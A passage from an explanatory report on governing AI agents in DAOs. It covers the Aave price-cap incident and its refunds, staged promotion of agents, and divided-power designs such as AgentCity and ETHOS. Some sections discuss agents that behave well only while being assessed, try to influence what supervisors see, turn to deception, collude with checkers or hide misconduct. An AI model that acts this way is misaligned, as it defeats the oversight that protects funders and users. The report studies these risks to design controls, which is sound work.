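LlamaRisk's argument is stronger. The DAO had adopted the program because snapshots had gone stale, so a stale snapshot was the obvious condition to test before the first run. The DAO could also have updated the ratio by ordinary vote before the program started, a remedy LlamaRisk proposed in *[Direct-to-AIP] CAPO SnapshotRatio Update Across Aave V3*. Chaos Labs' promised safeguards include comparing each new cap with the current rate, which is the check LlamaRisk said was missing. Rekt also relays a report that the program had calculated a similar mismatch about a month earlier, before it was connected to Aave. If that is right, the developers' own data had already shown the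 problem.

LlamaRisk had an interest in the dispute because it was asking for the power to co-sign manual changes to Aave's settings. Its technical point doesn't depend on that interest, and neither does its recommendation that someone publicly analyze the worst update an agent's limits permit before the DAO approves the agent. Such an analysis would have shown that this program could have cut the ratio to about 1.1225 and undervalued wstETH by more than 8%, if the 3% limit applied to decreases too, as its wording suggests.

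In a later discussion, *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, LlamaRisk proposed an hours-long timelock on automated updates so that monitors could block a bad one. A delay might be harmful when an interest-rate program has to respond to a sudden shortage of cash, but a few more hours would have made almost no difference for a price cap that had gone more than a year without an update.

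### Who was to pay

The day after the liquidations, TokenLogic, which helps manage the DAO's treasury, proposed refunding every affected borrower. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) and a later update in the same thread account for the money as follows.

| Item | ETH |
|---|---|
| Borrowers' losses, plus 1 ETH for goodwill | 513.48 |
| Refund from the company that assembled the block | −141.60 |
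| Liquidation fees that Aave had collected | −13.32 |
| Returned by one of the traders after talks with BGD Labs | −41.62 |
| Left for the DAO's treasury to pay | 316.94 |

The largest recovery was partly luck. A trader had paid to have a liquidation placed right after the program's update, and the auction's default rules give 90% of such a payment to the sender of the first of the two transactions. That sender was an automation service run by Chainlink, which agreed to pass the money on to the DAO.

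The plan included no payment from Chaos Labs. One delegate supported refunding borrowers immediately but called automatic bailouts a moral hazard, since a firm that never pays for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them. The delegate wanted Chaos Labs to repay the treasury, directly or through deductions from its fees, and asked who had approved the update. Chaos Labs replied with a description of its testing process but didn't say who had approved the update. Another member objected that TokenLogic was skipping the usual preliminary vote.

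At the day's price, 317 ETH was worth about $650,000, a little over a fifth of the $3 million that the DAO paid Chaos Labs each year. But Chaos Labs said it was already doing the work at a loss, so demanding that it repay this sum after the event might have driven it away. A deposit agreed in advance would have avoided the need to negotiate repayment afterwards.

### Chaos Labs leaves

In April 2026, Chaos Labs announced it was ending its work for Aave. yyctrader reported in *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding* that Chaos Labs was the third core contributor to leave in about two months, after BGD Labs and the Aave Chan Initiative, a governance group.

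Chaos Labs gave three reasons for leaving. The other departures had increased its workload and the risk of mistakes. Aave's new version, V4, would add more work and legal exposure on an architecture Chaos Labs would have designed differently. It had also lost money on the job for three years. Aave Labs, the company developing V4, had supported raising the budget to $5 million, but Chaos Labs said it needed at least $8 million and that money alone wouldn't settle their disagreement over how to manage risk. Aave Labs replied that Chaos Labs had also asked for terms Aave Labs wouldn't accept, including being the only risk manager.

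The announcement didn't mention the liquidations. A member brought them up in the replies, but neither company named them there as a cause of the departure. The liquidations may have damaged the relationship, or the contract might have ended anyway.

The departure did show how much Aave had relied on one supplier. In its application to renew its contract, LlamaRisk wrote that Aave had lost the automated infrastructure run by the departing firm. It proposed replacements that the DAO could own and inspect.

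### The six questions for the price-cap update

The people at risk were borrowers, lenders and token holders.

| Question | Answer | What was in place beforehand | What people chose to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable party | Yes | The DAO knew which firm ran the program | Chaos Labs publicly accepted responsibility |
| Mandate | Partly | Votes limited the ratio and growth rate, but not the date | |
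| Record | Partly | The ledger showed the update and every liquidation | Chaos Labs explained the error but kept the code private |
| Explanation | Partly | Token holders could end the firm's contract, but the authorizing proposals set no duty to explain | Chaos Labs published a report and answered some questions |
| Override | No | Two firms could correct a price, but not within two minutes | They corrected it after four hours |
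| Remedy | Partly | Aave's fees went to the treasury automatically | Others returned 183 ETH, and TokenLogic proposed that the treasury pay the rest |

The architecture helped somewhat, because the DAO kept the power to revoke the program's permissions and LlamaRisk could use the public ledger to calculate the losses without Chaos Labs' help. But the code automatically directed only 13.32 ETH of the roughly 512 ETH that borrowers lost, less than 3%, to the party that would compensate them.

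The rest depended on companies willing to return money and on a treasury that Chaos Labs put at $140 million. A DAO with $500,000 could not have covered the bill. The correction also depended on BGD Labs and Chaos Labs, which both had to sign manual changes. Within weeks, both had left or announced that they were leaving. LlamaRisk and Aave Labs took over the two roles, but a similar error during a gap in the handover could have left the price wrong for much longer than four hours.

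## Giving an agent more autonomy in stages

Aave's price-cap program got its powers partly because other programs from the same firm had a long record of updates, but its first update went wrong. Under progressive autonomy, a DAO starts an agent on a narrow task and bases any wider powers on that agent's own record, though it is hard to know how much a good record proves.

### The cycle and who runs it

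The DAO records everything the agent does at the starting level, including each action that a person corrected. After each set period or number of actions, someone reviews the record and decides whether to widen, keep or withdraw the agent's powers.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) turns this cycle into a precise rule for office work. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It begins by only observing, then writes drafts that a supervisor checks in full, then produces work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally works alone. Every promotion after the first requires a person's authorization and a correction rate that is both below a threshold and lower than it was three review periods earlier. Read literally, the rule would never promote an agent that made no mistakes, because a rate of zero can't fall. Software lowers the level without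 waiting for a person's approval when corrections become too frequent or requests too unfamiliar.

In a DAO, different people could take the different steps.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Set the highest level and the conditions for reaching each one | Members, by vote |
| Check the record | A reviewer whom the agent's operator doesn't pay |
| Promote, up to the highest level | A named officer, after a delay in which members can object |
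| Demote | The smart contract automatically, or any one of several guardians |
| Restore a lost level | The same officer, on new evidence |
| Go beyond the highest level | Members, in a new vote |

The fixed ceiling matters because good results can otherwise keep raising an agent's powers without end, as *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in financial firms. Teams relax one confirmation requirement after another until a system has the powers of a high-risk deployment but still has the governance of a cautious pilot project, though nobody decided that it should.

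Demotion should be faster than promotion because demoting an agent too late can do more harm than demoting it unnecessarily. If the translation DAO demotes its grants agent without good reason, Ines has to spend some evenings reading applications. If it demotes a faulty agent a month late, it could lose $10,000. The argument is weaker for an agent that sets interest rates, since switching it off during a crash could also do harm, and an attacker might trigger a demotion at a convenient moment. Members therefore need to decide in advance what happens to the task after a demotion. For example, they might hold the last rate for a day while a person takes over.

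A demotion must also apply to actions already under way. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) gives the example of a trade that waits in a queue with a valid authorization while new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. Each authorization has a version number, so the checkpoint at the end of the queue rejects the outdated authorization. In a DAO, the queue is often a timelock, and the contract should recheck every waiting payment against the new limits.

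### Five roles as permissions

Each stage needs a definition that a contract can enforce. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles for the user. Suppose the translation DAO had used these roles to introduce its grants agent gradually, with Ines as the user.

| Role | What the user does | Permission in the translation DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and decides, while the agent helps on request | The agent can read applications and answer questions, but has no blockchain account |
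| Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over any part of it | The agent can also draft assessments and payments, which Ines can edit; only she can submit a payment |
| Consultant | Gives direction and feedback while the agent leads | The agent draws up the month's grants and revises the list after her comments; the contract pays only from a list she has signed |
| Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and clears obstacles | The agent can pay grants of up to $100 alone; larger ones wait for her signature |
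| Observer | Watches, with an emergency stop as the only control | The agent can pay any grant within the contract's limits; she can shut it down but not change a single grant |

In the original example, Ines had 48 hours to cancel a payment, which put her role between approver and observer. The agent didn't need her consent, but she could stop one grant without shutting everything down.

The DAO could choose the agent's starting role by adapting a test that Feng and colleagues propose. It would run the agent on old applications without human help, then gradually add human involvement until the results met its standard.

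These roles describe how involved the user is, not how much money is at stake. An agent that needs approval for $1 million payments can do more damage through one careless approval than an unsupervised agent with a $50 budget. A DAO should avoid changing the role and the spending limit in the same promotion, so that if something goes wrong, the reviewer can tell which change to undo.

Some tasks should never reach the observer stage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse, and adjust permissions for other tasks according to their risk. Few blockchain payments are easy to reverse, so a small limit or a delay has to keep the risk low instead.

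### Oversight that grows with autonomy

*AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini, calls for "progressive" governance of agents. In *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Larsen (2025) recommends logs, an identity tag on each action and real-time monitoring for every agent, with more oversight for more capable agents. Joshi and colleagues describe the same principle as oversight in proportion to autonomy, which suits a DAO better because a very capable model that only writes summaries needs less watching than a weak one that can spend money.

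This is compatible with the five roles, even though the user does less at each step, because approving actions is only one kind of oversight. When Ines stops signing each grant, the DAO needs fuller logs, audits of a random sample and a stop button that someone has tested.

The World Economic Forum's later playbook, *AI Agents in Action* (2026), explains why adding more approvals often fails. Reviewers get tired, come to trust the agent's recommendation, and can't read as fast as it acts. The playbook recommends saving reviewers' attention for consequential decisions, rotating reviewers, and testing them on cases with known answers. It also requires new evidence and a recorded sign-off by the person who accepts the risk before an agent gets wider authority. These recommendations come from workshops and interviews with practitioners, so they reflect experience more than controlled tests.

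### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that a single action fails. If the actions are independent, the chance of completing *n* of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper bound is 6% after 50 actions without a failure and 0.25% after 1,200.

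The agent may fail much less often than this, or never. The bound means only that an agent with a failure rate above 6% would probably have failed at least once in 50 attempts. Even the 0.25% figure for 1,200 actions leaves room for failures, since an agent that fails at that rate has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,200 actions.

To turn the bound into a promotion rule, members need three more numbers: *m*, the number of actions the agent could take in the next period; *L*, the largest loss from one action; and *B*, the average loss they will accept per period. The expected loss is at most (3/n) × m × L, so the agent needs a clean record of at least

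n = 3 × m × L / B

Suppose Ines has checked every grant so far, and members are considering letting the agent pay without her. It could make 20 grants a month of $500 each, and members will accept an average loss of $250 a month. The agent then needs 3 × 20 × 500 / 250 = 120 grants without a failure, which takes six months. If members also wanted to raise the maximum grant to $2,000, the agent would need 480 grants, which takes two years at the same pace.

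After a single failure, the agent can keep its count instead of restarting from zero. The 3 in the formula then becomes about 4.74, so the agent needs 190 grants instead of 120.

The DAO needs less evidence if its override works. If tests showed that Ines could catch and cancel 80% of bad payments during a 48-hour delay, the average loss from a bad grant would be at most $100, and 24 clean grants would be enough. But the rule limits only the average loss. The DAO could still lose the full $10,000 in the worst month, so it must keep its spending cap and reserve.

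### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that each action is independent evidence. If actions come in batches of ten that succeed or fail together, 1,200 actions provide only 120 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.25% to 2.5%. Similarly, hundreds of interest-rate changes during a calm month only test the agent in a calm market. Shajari describes a trading agent whose evaluation assumed a certain level of volatility. A severe disruption makes that evidence irrelevant even if the agent hasn't changed, and the proposed system would respond by cutting the agent's position limits, requiring human approval or restricting it to recommendations. Shajari tested the system in simulated trading, not in a live market.

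A record on one task is also weak evidence about a different task. Aave's price-cap program is the clearest case, since the earlier updates had mostly changed other settings. Weber and Taneja found a milder case in a pilot that used an AI model as the judge. When requests moved to unfamiliar topics, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step was just 0.770. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and no significance tests, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the average hid a low score on one measure. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) therefore describes a design for network-repair agents in which an agent is demoted separately for each type of incident. Even raising a grants agent's limit changes its task, because someone who wouldn't bother to forge an application for $500 might do it for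 $5,000.

The model itself may also change. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", with which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new model, tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate. Requiring an exact match with the approved version would catch every change, but *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* notes that it would also reject many harmless ones. It could even make promotion impossible, for example if the translation DAO needs six months of grants and its supplier replaces the model every four months.

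*Soei* (2026), a proposal for agents that write software, suggests getting around this by replaying past tasks after an upgrade and automatically demoting the agent if its results get worse. The translation DAO could run its last 120 applications through the new model, along with some recent frauds that the old model never processed. That would take an afternoon, but old cases can't show how the new model would handle a trick nobody has tried yet.

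Unnoticed failures make a record look better than it is. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors occasionally. Suppose the DAO plants 20 bad recommendations in Ines's queue and she catches 15. If she catches real failures at the same 75% rate, the upper bound after 120 clean grants is 3.3% rather than 2.5%, and the agent needs 160 grants to qualify. She is also less likely to hear about honest applicants whom the agent wrongly rejected, unless someone rereads a sample of the rejections.

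The most troubling possibility is that an agent behaves well because it is being assessed. Collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal this, since such an agent would produce the same spotless record as an honest one. In its playbook, the World Economic Forum tells testers to allow for deceptive behavior and lists warning signs, such as collecting unusual credentials or trying to influence what supervisors see, but it doesn't estimate how common such behavior is. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* argues that results from an agent's own sessions may support a claim that it is reliable, but that a security claim also needs outside evidence, such as an independent audit.

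A human operator can use the same strategy by running an honest agent on $500 grants until it reaches the $200,000 stage, then replacing the model. Random audits after each promotion make this riskier for the operator. A deposit larger than the possible gain protects better because it doesn't depend on the agent's record.

### How Aave widened and withdrew powers

Most staged schemes for AI agents are still plans or small tests. Aave comes closest to a working example, although its price-cap program followed fixed rules. In October 2024, BGD Labs' *[ARFC]. Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation* asked members to let software adjust the interest rates on one token in one market. The base rate could change by at most half a percentage point a day. It also let Chaos Labs change a much longer list of settings by hand. The proposal kept the limits on these changes tight to "not deposit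 too much trust to start with", and BGD Labs would check each update for the first month or two. Members approved the proposal almost unanimously.

By November 2025, the software's powers covered ceilings on deposits and loans, interest rates on several tokens, price caps, and collateral terms for one family of tokens, according to Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*. It could also halt lending against that family in an emergency. Members kept control of the permissions and voted on the extensions, so this was not the silent drift that Joshi and colleagues describe. But neither proposal set an error rate or a number of updates that would justify wider powers. The extra review in 2024 was due to end after a set period, whatever the results.

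The automation ended in April 2026 because its supplier, Chaos Labs, left. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) reported that the system had published no updates since April 8. LlamaRisk went back to doing the work by hand and planned to automate it again gradually. Arbitrum's cut to Event Horizon's voting power also reduced autonomy, but neither change was a response to a failure rate crossing a threshold.

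### Keeping the ability to take powers back

Demoting an agent works only if someone else can do its job. Chaos Labs said its infrastructure had helped Aave grow to more than 250 markets on 19 blockchains, with hundreds of updates a month. LlamaRisk, which had 16 full-time staff, said it could cover everything, but not with its existing resources. It was about to ask for a larger budget, which gave it a reason to emphasize the workload. Still, Aave was fortunate that LlamaRisk already knew the system. If a DAO had let its only expert go after an agent performed well for a year, it would have had nobody to take over the work.

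Regular practice takes little time by comparison. Ines could assess one application in ten before seeing the agent's verdict, or about two a month if the agent receives 20. That would keep her familiar with the work and give the DAO an independent check on the agent. Once a year, members could switch the agent off for a week and see how long the queue gets.

Members may also need an agent's own votes to reach the quorum for ending its powers. In the earlier example of an AI delegate with 4 million votes, people cast 11 million votes and the quorum was 12 million. If those people all voted to end the delegate's powers and its operator withheld the 4 million, the motion would fail for lack of a quorum. The DAO could prevent this by excluding an agent's votes from decisions about its own powers and lowering the quorum to match. Better still, the powers could expire every six months unless members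 renewed them, so that low turnout would end the delegation instead of prolonging it.

Old permissions also need to be revoked. When Aave moved its automated programs to new contracts, *AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents* included revoking the old contracts' permissions. After Chaos Labs stopped sending updates in 2026, its system still had access, and LlamaRisk had to prepare a separate proposal to remove it. Until members act on such a proposal, anyone who obtains the unused credentials might be able to send an update.

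### The six questions for staged autonomy

The decision here is whether to widen an agent's powers.

| Question | A promotion rule alone | Aave's extensions, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable party | No: a formula can't answer for the promotion it allows | Partly: named firms proposed them, but nobody had the job of certifying the record |
| Mandate | Yes, if members vote on the conditions and the ceiling | Partly: members voted on the powers, but without conditions for earning them |
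| Record | Partly: it counts only the failures that someone noticed | Partly: the updates were public, but the code that calculated them was not |
| Explanation | No | Partly: the firms answered questions before the votes, but had no duty to defend the decision later |
| Override | Partly: demotion can be automatic, but someone has to take over the work | Partly: members could revoke permissions, but the replacement team needed more resources |
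| Remedy | No: a demotion compensates nobody | No: the proposals required no deposit from the firm |

A DAO can fix most of the problems in the first column by naming an officer who must sign each promotion, defend it before a panel, and put down a deposit that grows with the agent's powers.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an agent should not operate at a level above the accountability its organization is prepared to accept. For the translation DAO, this means limiting the agent's autonomy to what the DAO can afford to lose, however good the agent's record is. At 20 grants a month, raising the maximum grant to $2,000 would increase the DAO's largest possible monthly loss from $10,000 to $40,000, and its reserve holds only $15,000. Even after 480 perfect grants, members should turn down the promotion unless they add $25,000 to the reserve or keep the monthly cap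 at $10,000.

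## Dividing powers among agents and humans

Suppose the translation DAO dismissed Ines and the panel and let a single agent write the grant criteria, choose the winners and review the finished translations. If the agent left originality out of the criteria, it could award a grant to a plagiarist and then find that the work met every criterion. A reviewer who hadn't written the criteria might notice the problem.

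Constitutions separate legislatures, governments and courts for much the same reason, and some designers want to divide powers among AI agents in a similar way. But each extra participant makes it harder to assign responsibility, which is known as the problem of many hands.

### The case against one agent doing everything

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) uses the term "Logic Monopoly" for cases where one agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own work. The paper proposes three branches as a remedy. Legislation sets the goal and limits of a job, execution does the work inside sealed hardware, and adjudication checks the output before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. Adjudication also sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO".

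Ruan supports the diagnosis with studies of agent failures. In one benchmark, mixed attacks on agents succeeded 84.3% of the time. In a simulated economy called La Serenissima, 31.4% of agents turned to deception during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded them for it. These results show that agents need supervision, but Ruan reports no comparison between agents with divided and undivided powers in either study, so it remains unshown whether dividing powers would help.

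The theory also borrows from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every society must meet four basic needs. Ruan calls Parsons's framework a "blueprint" and derives more than sixty institutions from it. But NetX's *VIII. The Social Layer*, part of a white paper on the same project, describes the framework as a completeness check applied after the design, so it lends the design little independent support. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation. NetX's *VII. The Agent Enterprise Economy* gives the project's token, NETX, a central role in commerce between agents, so the project has a financial interest in agent economies.

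### How AgentCity divides a job

AgentCity applies this theory to an economy in which agents with different owners work together. Agents write the working rules, software enforces them and humans judge disputes.

Suppose the funders want a software manual translated into ten languages. An agent proposes a way to split up the job and finds enough sponsors, normally five. The agents look at past performance data, take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds. Each agent then ranks all the proposals, and the vote counts if 60% of agents take part. The proposal that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes. Software checks it against limits humans set, and a clerk agent enters the proposal's terms into a contract template.

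Agents then bid for the tasks. The system scores each bid as

score = 0.6 × reputation × skill match + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

Reputation and skill match run from 0 to 1. On a task with a $1,000 budget, an agent with a reputation of 0.9 and a skill match of 0.8 scores 0.512 if it bids $800. A newcomer with the same skill match starts with a reputation of 0.5 and has to bid less than $320 to beat that agent. AgentCity limits how much of the work one agent can take, but the formula still favors established agents.

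The winner does the work and submits a hash of its log before anyone assesses the result, so it can't change the log later without being detected. The check depends on the task. Software can verify a calculation exactly, several agents can classify the same text and compare answers, and a person has to approve anything subjective, which would probably include a translation.

If something goes wrong, a panel of at least five human judges can freeze the agent or penalize its owner, who may lose part of a deposit.

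### Who writes which rules

| Level of rules | Who writes them | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Humans | Who may take part, and for what purpose |
| Procedural | Humans | How agents vote and work, and how judges settle disputes |
| Operational | Agents | How to split a job, with budgets, deadlines and quality standards |

The agents thus govern their tasks, but they can't govern their institutions by changing the voting procedure, making a bad reputation fade more slowly, or adding new contract templates.

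Four types of contract implement the rules. An AgentContract registers an agent, its owner and its deposit. A ManagementContract lists what each clerk agent may do. A ServiceContract stores a hash of each program that agents use. A CollaborationContract holds the tasks, budgets and payments for one job.

The three branches are not fully separate. A clerk agent called the Regulator supplies the evidence for debates, checks whether bidding is fair and can authorize changes to reputations, so it has a part in making rules, assigning work and judging it. AgentCity assumes that all four clerk agents are trustworthy and leaves attacks on them for later research. The human panel can also amend the constitution that it enforces.

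### The chain to a human owner

AgentCity addresses the problem of many hands by having every agent, tool and sub-agent inherit its creator's human owner. If an agent builds and hires a helper that cheats, the penalty goes to the person at the top of the chain. This is a good solution if the chain leads to a real person.

The published registration code checks that the owner's address isn't blank, but it doesn't require the owner's signature, so an agent could name a stranger as its owner. A clerk agent is supposed to verify the link between agent and owner.

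### The planned experiment

AgentCity's designers have pre-registered a test, publishing their predictions before seeing the results. The main experiment has 23 predictions, each with an outcome that would count against it.

In each run, 200 agents share a pool of funds and have 200 rounds to complete ten milestones of 25 tasks each. The designers give 60% of the agents cooperative personalities, 25% self-interested ones and 15% hostile ones. They plan ten runs under each of four conditions.

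| Condition | Governance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | No rules or contracts |
| Emergent | Agents discuss norms, and prompts tell them to comply |
| Structural | Agents vote on rules, and contracts enforce them |
| Full | Structural, plus funders, financial incentives and simulated human judges |

At round 100, the designers add 15 hostile agents, five of which vote as a bloc. They also remove 20 agents with high reputations and mark a finished milestone as failed.

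They predict that agents will complete at least eight milestones under Full and fewer than four under Baseline. They also expect contracts to produce better compliance than prompts, and the system to catch at least 80% of voting blocs within two rounds of voting. A second experiment varies the population from 50 to 1,000 agents to test whether governance overhead grows more slowly than the population.

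The designers have reported no results from either experiment, only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. The conditions led to measurably different behavior in the pilot, but it was far too small to test the predictions. Without results, nobody can check for departures from the plan. The plan also doesn't name the main model, which is an important choice. One part describes using a single main model, with a second for some of the runs, while another describes using three.

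### What the experiment could show

The step from Emergent to Structural comes close to testing whether enforced limits work better than instructions, a question that earlier research on bounded agents left open. But that step also introduces formal votes on the rules, so either change could explain an improvement. Full adds money and judges together, so the effect of the judges can't be isolated. Testing Ruan's theory would require another condition in which one agent holds all three powers under the same contracts and deposits.

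*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes a separate experiment that tests whether economic differences come from announced roles or from enforceable rights over scarce resources. Each of its 24 simulated worlds has six identical agents, which start with 38 units of energy and use at least three a day, so they need new energy within 13 days to last the full 25. AgentCity's designers could isolate the judges' effect in a similar way, by comparing a panel that can freeze agents with one that has the title but not that power.

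*AI Agent Economics* counts each world as one observation, rather than each agent, because agents in the same world affect one another. AgentCity's plan does the same, so each condition has only ten observations, even with 200 agents per run. Ten observations are enough to detect very large effects but not moderate ones.

The test for detecting voting blocs is especially weak. Each run gives one yes-or-no result, and the system passes only if the designers can rule out a true detection rate of 50%. At their significance level, this requires catching the bloc in all ten runs. A system that caught 80% of blocs would pass only 11% of the time, not the 55% that the designers calculate.

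A simulation can still reveal loopholes and compare sets of rules before anyone risks real money. It can't test AgentCity's central claim that people will correct their agents if they have to pay for the agents' misconduct, because no real owner loses money and a program with fixed rules takes the place of the human judge. The designers predict that penalties will decline during a run, but a decline could mean either that agents are behaving better or that they are hiding their misconduct better.

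### Same model, same owner

Separate branches offer little protection if they all run on one model. As with AI votes, they may all make the same mistake. A person who secretly owns agents in several branches could also have one agent approve another's work.

The designers estimate how often three agents would catch a subtly manipulated piece of work. They assume that each honest checker has a 50% chance of spotting the problem, that each checker has a 12% chance of colluding with the cheat, and that AgentCity accepts work if two of the three agree. Their formula counts the cheat as caught if most checkers are honest and at least one of them spots the problem. But a single objection wouldn't block the work under this rule, so the last column corrects for this.

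| Checkers colluding | Chance of this happening | Caught, by the designers' formula | Caught, if two must object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 87.5% | 50% |
| One | 27.9% | 75% | 25% |
| Two or three | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 80.5% | 41% |

Three checkers who vote this way do worse than one honest checker. AgentCity could get back to about 80% by sending the work to a person whenever any checker objects, though honest workers would then face more false alarms.

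Using different models matters much more under that rule. If all the checkers share a model and reach identical judgments, the designers' estimate falls from 80.5% to 48%. The designers therefore recommend models from several suppliers. Models from different companies can still share training data and blind spots, so a DAO should test them together. If two models each miss 20% of planted errors and their mistakes are independent, about 4% of the errors should get past both. If 15% get past both, the second model adds little.

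Shared models also make blocs harder to identify. AgentCity looks for agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways, but honest agents that run on the same model may do this too. Even agents that run on different models can match by chance. Five proposals have only 120 possible rankings, so if 200 agents ranked them at random, about 166 pairs would match exactly.

Another reply is to make owners put down deposits. To deter cheating, the deposit must be at least

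deposit = gain from cheating ÷ (chance of detection × share confiscated)

If cheating could gain $100,000, each owner has to lock up about $376,000 to be deterred, assuming the designers' 80.5% chance of detection and a penalty of a third of the deposit. At a 41% chance of detection, the required deposit nearly doubles. The designers acknowledge that the prototype's deposits would deter only cheating worth about ten cents. They also concede that large deposits favor wealthy operators. This could leave fewer owners in the market, which would make common ownership more likely. Confiscating the whole deposit would reduce the problem, because a $124,000 deposit would then carry the same penalty.

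Human judges don't share a model's blind spots, but they also need to be independent. AgentCity excludes judges whose address is linked to an agent in the case, but a judge could get around this by using a second address. For a $100,000 job, each of seven judges would deposit about $14,300. The designers assume that bribing a judge costs as much as the deposit, so bribing five would cost about $71,000, and someone who could steal the full $100,000 would still make a profit. Each deposit would need to exceed $20,000 to make the bribes unprofitable.

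The judges' funding creates another conflict, because the treasury that pays them gets much of its income from confiscated deposits, about 61% a month in the designers' example of a busy economy. The treasury still loses about $48,000 a month in that example, mainly through bonuses for agents with good reputations.

Judges also have limited time. AgentCity makes the connections between programs public, but a person still has to inspect them. The designers describe a job with 150 connections, which would take 12.5 hours to inspect at five minutes each. They guess that a human reviewer would notice a well-hidden fault in a contract's code only 30–50% of the time.

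### ETHOS: a registry for all agents

AgentCity governs agents that join its economy. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for agents everywhere, called the Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System (ETHOS). It would register each agent globally and record its audits, performance and assignment to one of four risk classes.

ETHOS would ban agents in the "unacceptable" class, such as those for mass surveillance. High-risk agents, including those that manage finances, would need frequent audits, insurance and registration as legal entities. Moderate-risk agents, such as customer-service bots, would need insurance and periodic audits. Minimal-risk agents could certify themselves, and insurance would be optional. Data feeds would report on each agent's performance, and smart contracts could change its class or revoke its certificates.

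These classes depend too much on an agent's job title. Chaffer and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that makes a large payment by mistake, and suggest that its user could have insured against the loss. But they also put personal assistants in the minimal-risk class, which doesn't require insurance. Assessing each type of decision separately would put payments in a higher class than calendar reminders.

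ETHOS also gives one DAO several powers that AgentCity tries to separate. The DAO's voters would set the risk thresholds, approve high-risk agents and revoke approval from any that broke the rules. The DAO would also run the process for settling disputes. Validators, who check the data on agents, could earn extra votes on the rules through accurate work. Independent verifiers would check the evidence in a dispute, but disputes are often not mainly about facts. In one of the proposal's examples, a relief agent sends supplies to big cities because remote communities are harder to reach. Even with a perfect record of what the agent did, people would still have to decide whether it was fair.

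Chaffer and colleagues call ETHOS conceptual and say it lacks empirical validation. Smart contracts, DAOs and data feeds already existed, but the proposal describes no working registry, insurance scheme or AI legal entity built for ETHOS. Two of the five authors listed Gemach DAO as their affiliation, and a third listed NPC Labs. These ties are relevant because ETHOS would need its own token to pay validators, though they don't prove that any author would profit.

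### The six questions for divided powers

For AgentCity, the decision examined here is whether to accept and pay for a finished task. For ETHOS, it is a decision by a registered agent that harms someone. The people at risk include funders, owners of other agents, and outsiders who rely on the work. The answers are based on the designs as written, since neither has a record of real use.

| Question | AgentCity | ETHOS |
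|---|---|---|
| Answerable party | Partly: each agent has an owner's address, but the code doesn't prove whose it is | Partly: developers and operators answer first, but a legal entity for the AI could take over their liability |
| Mandate | Yes: each job's contract sets a budget, deadline and quality standard | Partly: a risk class sets the level of oversight, not what the agent may do |
| Record | Partly: contracts record each step, but not what happens inside the programs | Partly: it would store inputs and reasoning, but nobody has shown that an outsider could reconstruct a decision |
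| Explanation | Partly: judges can examine the logs, but no listed rule makes the owner answer questions | Partly: it has a process for disputes, but no clear duty for operators to reply |
| Override | Partly: software and judges can freeze an agent, but no timed test exists | Partly: it could freeze registered agents, but others could operate outside the registry |
| Remedy | Partly: an insurance pool covers honest agents, but outsiders have no clear way to claim | Partly: it requires insurance for riskier agents, but names no insurer |

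A small DAO can divide powers without building a whole economy. The translation DAO's members could keep writing the criteria while a second agent, running on another supplier's model, checks for copied text. If it found any, the contract would hold the payment until Ines reviewed the case. Tomás would no longer have to notice the theft himself within 48 hours. The panel would still judge Ines's decisions, and its members should have no stake in either agent.

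## Who can stop an agent or reverse what it did

Ines can easily stop a grant that the contract is holding for her review, because the money hasn't moved. Other interventions have to be made with less warning, or after the harm has happened. For each one, a DAO needs to know who may act, how fast they can do it, and what a dishonest person could do with the same power.

### Timelocks and vetoes

A timelock gives people time to stop an approved instruction, but someone with the power to cancel it still has to read it and notice the fault. At Aave, five members of a nine-member group can cancel a proposal (TokenLogic, 2026, *Governance Framework v2*). Five dishonest members could therefore block changes that voters had approved, but they couldn't pass any of their own. At Sky, token holders can cancel a waiting proposal themselves by voting for a small contract that drops it (ChainSecurity,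 *Sky Protego Audit*).

Delay can also help attackers, because a proposal to repair a security flaw may reveal the flaw a day or more before the repair takes effect. Sky has therefore prepared some emergency actions that skip the timelock, according to ChainSecurity's *Sky DSSEmergencySpells Audit*.

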